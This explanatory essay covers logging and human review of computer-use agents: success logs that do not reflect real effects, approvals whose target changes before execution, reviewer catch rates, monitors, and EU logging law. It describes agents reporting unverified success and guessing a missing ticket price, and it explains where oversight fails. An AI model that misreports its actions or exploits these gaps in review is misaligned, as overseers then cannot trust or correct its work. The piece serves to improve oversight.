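*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people check an agent's work, describes a participant who ordered food through an agent. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

Logs often record three facts as one: the harness sent a command, the application received it, and it had the intended effect. In the Acme example, a dialog may cover the button so that it never receives the click, or the button may receive the click but the server rejects the deletion because Acme has an unpaid invoice. If the harness writes "deleted Acme Ltd" as soon as it sends the click, the entry is false in both cases. The version of Agentless that answers every edit with a success message is an extreme case, because a log of those messages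 shows only that the model made the calls.

Hybrid Computer Use, the desktop interface from Wang and colleagues, reports separately whether input was sent and what it changed. When an action fails, the response begins with an error code and a note on whether any input was sent. The code `stale_ref` means the harness sent nothing, so the agent can safely look again and retry. The code `effect_unknown` means input may have gone out, so the agent has to inspect the application before retrying. After a completed call, the response lists what changed for each target, such as a checkbox going from unchecked to checked, or gives "no visible change" or "unknown" with a reason.

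In one recorded run, the agent typed the name of a vaccine into a search box. The response showed the name in the box but included a warning that delivery to the intended target was unverified. A log with a single "success" field could not record both the result and the warning.

A change on the screen can also differ from the effect the user wants. Wang and colleagues instruct the agent to confirm a file change by reading the saved file, and a website change by reloading the page. If the Acme row disappears from the page, it may still be in the database. Reloading the page gives better evidence that it was deleted there too.

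Tactile, the Mac tool layer from Liu and colleagues, records what the agent observed, which target it selected, what it did, what the action returned and how well the result was verified. If the evidence of success is weak, the trace records that instead of marking the step as confirmed. A developer can then locate a failure, for example by checking whether the right button was missing from the accessibility data, a filter dropped it, or the agent chose it but operated it in an unsuitable way.

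To make the second diagnosis, the developer needs both the complete list of elements and the shortened one the model saw. In a recorded Zoom session, the complete list grew to 468 elements when a date picker opened. Liu and colleagues use such runs to illustrate the traces but don't measure whether reviewers find more failures with the traces.

### What a person approves

An approval request is a record that someone reads before the action. They approve a description, but the resolver may not pick the target until afterwards. Suppose the agent proposes a click at (412, 318), the harness describes it as "delete Acme Ltd", and the user approves it half a minute later. Before the user approves, a colleague adds a customer at the top of the table, which moves every row down. The click then deletes the customer listed above Acme, but the log shows an approved deletion of Acme.

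To prevent this, the harness can find the record first, show the user its number and contents, and check after approval that neither has changed. It should then run exactly the call it showed. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that the action could change between approval and execution in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could test this.

The source of the description also matters. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models, and no humans, as approvers. The models refused 30% of wrong actions when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they saw the exact call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the exact call, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

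### How many wrong actions people catch

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked for 12 decisions on an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices.

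| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The drop from the first display to the last is too large to attribute to chance, but the differences between neighbouring displays are less certain. After adjustment, stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. The 11.7-point gain from exact arguments could also be due to chance, because there were only 20 people per display.

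To catch the invoice problem, a reviewer has to know what the file came from, because the exact arguments show only a file name and a recipient that both look fine. Hossain and colleagues' monitor therefore records which files the agent used to make each new one. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 48 without the links between files and 51 with parts of the log missing.

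Stating an action's consequences helps reviewers catch unsafe requests, but they also refuse more harmless ones and take longer to decide. If ten of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers behaved as people did in the study, those shown short descriptions would approve five or six of the unsafe requests and refuse about 82 harmless ones. Those shown the consequences would approve two or three and refuse about 141, and would spend nearly five more hours deciding, based on the study's median decision times. In practice, reviewers would probably become less careful because unsafe requests would be so rare.

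Slow decisions also give the target more time to change. In the earlier example of a screen that changes once a minute on average, the screen has a 24% chance of changing during the median decision if the reviewer reads a short description, and a 47% chance if the reviewer reads the full log. Checking the target again afterwards is therefore more important when the reviewer has more to read.

Reviewing finished work is difficult too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, an agent had to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 completed attempts, it estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six participants noticed. In the second, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked reasonable. In the third, a new display that listed the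 task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but didn't make their judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer with the new display.

People watching an agent live also miss things. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes eight participants who switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant who hadn't turned on action previews didn't notice that the agent had put four croissants in the cart.

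Many users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which could contain any code. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A long series of approvals in a log is therefore weak evidence that anybody examined the actions.

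No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how well reviewers judge the same action when it is written as a coordinate click, a named button, a typed call and a script. Hossain and colleagues come closest, but they compared short descriptions with exact arguments only for tool calls. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave all its groups the same action descriptions and varied only which actions needed approval.

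*OSGuard* (2026) could be a starting point for comparing ways to record an action. In it, a model receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and a proposed action, then decides whether to allow the action. An action on the wrong target counts as unsafe. Researchers could write each action in several forms and count how many wrong targets people and models catch with each form.

### Logging standards and legal duties

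OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its developers have been drafting conventions for AI agents. In the 2025 versions, the log entry for each tool call included the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result were optional because they may contain sensitive data. With the default settings, the log would show that the agent called `delete_customer` but not which customer it deleted. Logging the arguments would add the customer's number, but the conventions had no standard field for what the customer's record contained before the deletion.

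Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The requirement was due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028.

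An agent that tidies a customer database is probably not high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't apply to it. Even for high-risk systems, the article mostly describes what the logs are for rather than what they must contain. Its only detailed list covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't explicitly require logs to record an object's state before and after an action.

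*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. Regulators may not read Article 12 so broadly, but the argument supports recording who authorised and who reviewed an action.

### The costs of a fuller log

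A screenshot of the customer table shows every other customer on the page, and a copy of a deleted record preserves what the user wanted to remove. If a person has asked a company to erase their data, a complete log may therefore still contain it. The AI Act doesn't settle this conflict between logging and erasure, because data-protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act (Article 2(7), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

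The harness could store a hash of the record instead. That would let a reviewer check whether a backup contains the same version, but not read or restore the record from the log. A hash also poorly protects short values such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Keeping full copies for a few weeks, with restricted access, seems a better compromise for most deletions.

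Full records are also large. For one window of the note-taking program Obsidian, the raw accessibility data came to 30,526 tokens, and Wang and colleagues' compact version came to 1,237. If a harness logged one such window at each of 30 steps, the raw log would be about 916,000 tokens and the compact one about 37,000. The raw log is cheap to store, but nobody will read that much to check one task. Raw data can also confuse people who read it. One participant in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* mistook accessibility-tree text for the agent's reasoning and gave a wrong account of what the agent had done. The harness can show reviewers the compact version and keep the raw one for disputes.

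Logs of typed calls are short and readable, but they don't show what the tool does internally. `delete_customer(id=1043)` might only hide the customer from the list, or it might also delete ten years of invoices and email the customer. The log entry is the same in each case, and its meaning may change when a developer updates the tool. A reviewer could easily find this entry more reassuring than a messy screenshot that shows the invoices disappearing.

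The tool can return a list of what it changed, but the list omits any change the developer didn't program it to report. The database's change log is better evidence of changes to data because it covers every row, whichever tool made the change. If the harness attaches the call's identifier to the database transaction, a reviewer can trace the agent's command to the rows it deleted. The change log would not include the farewell email, so the mail server needs to log the same identifier.
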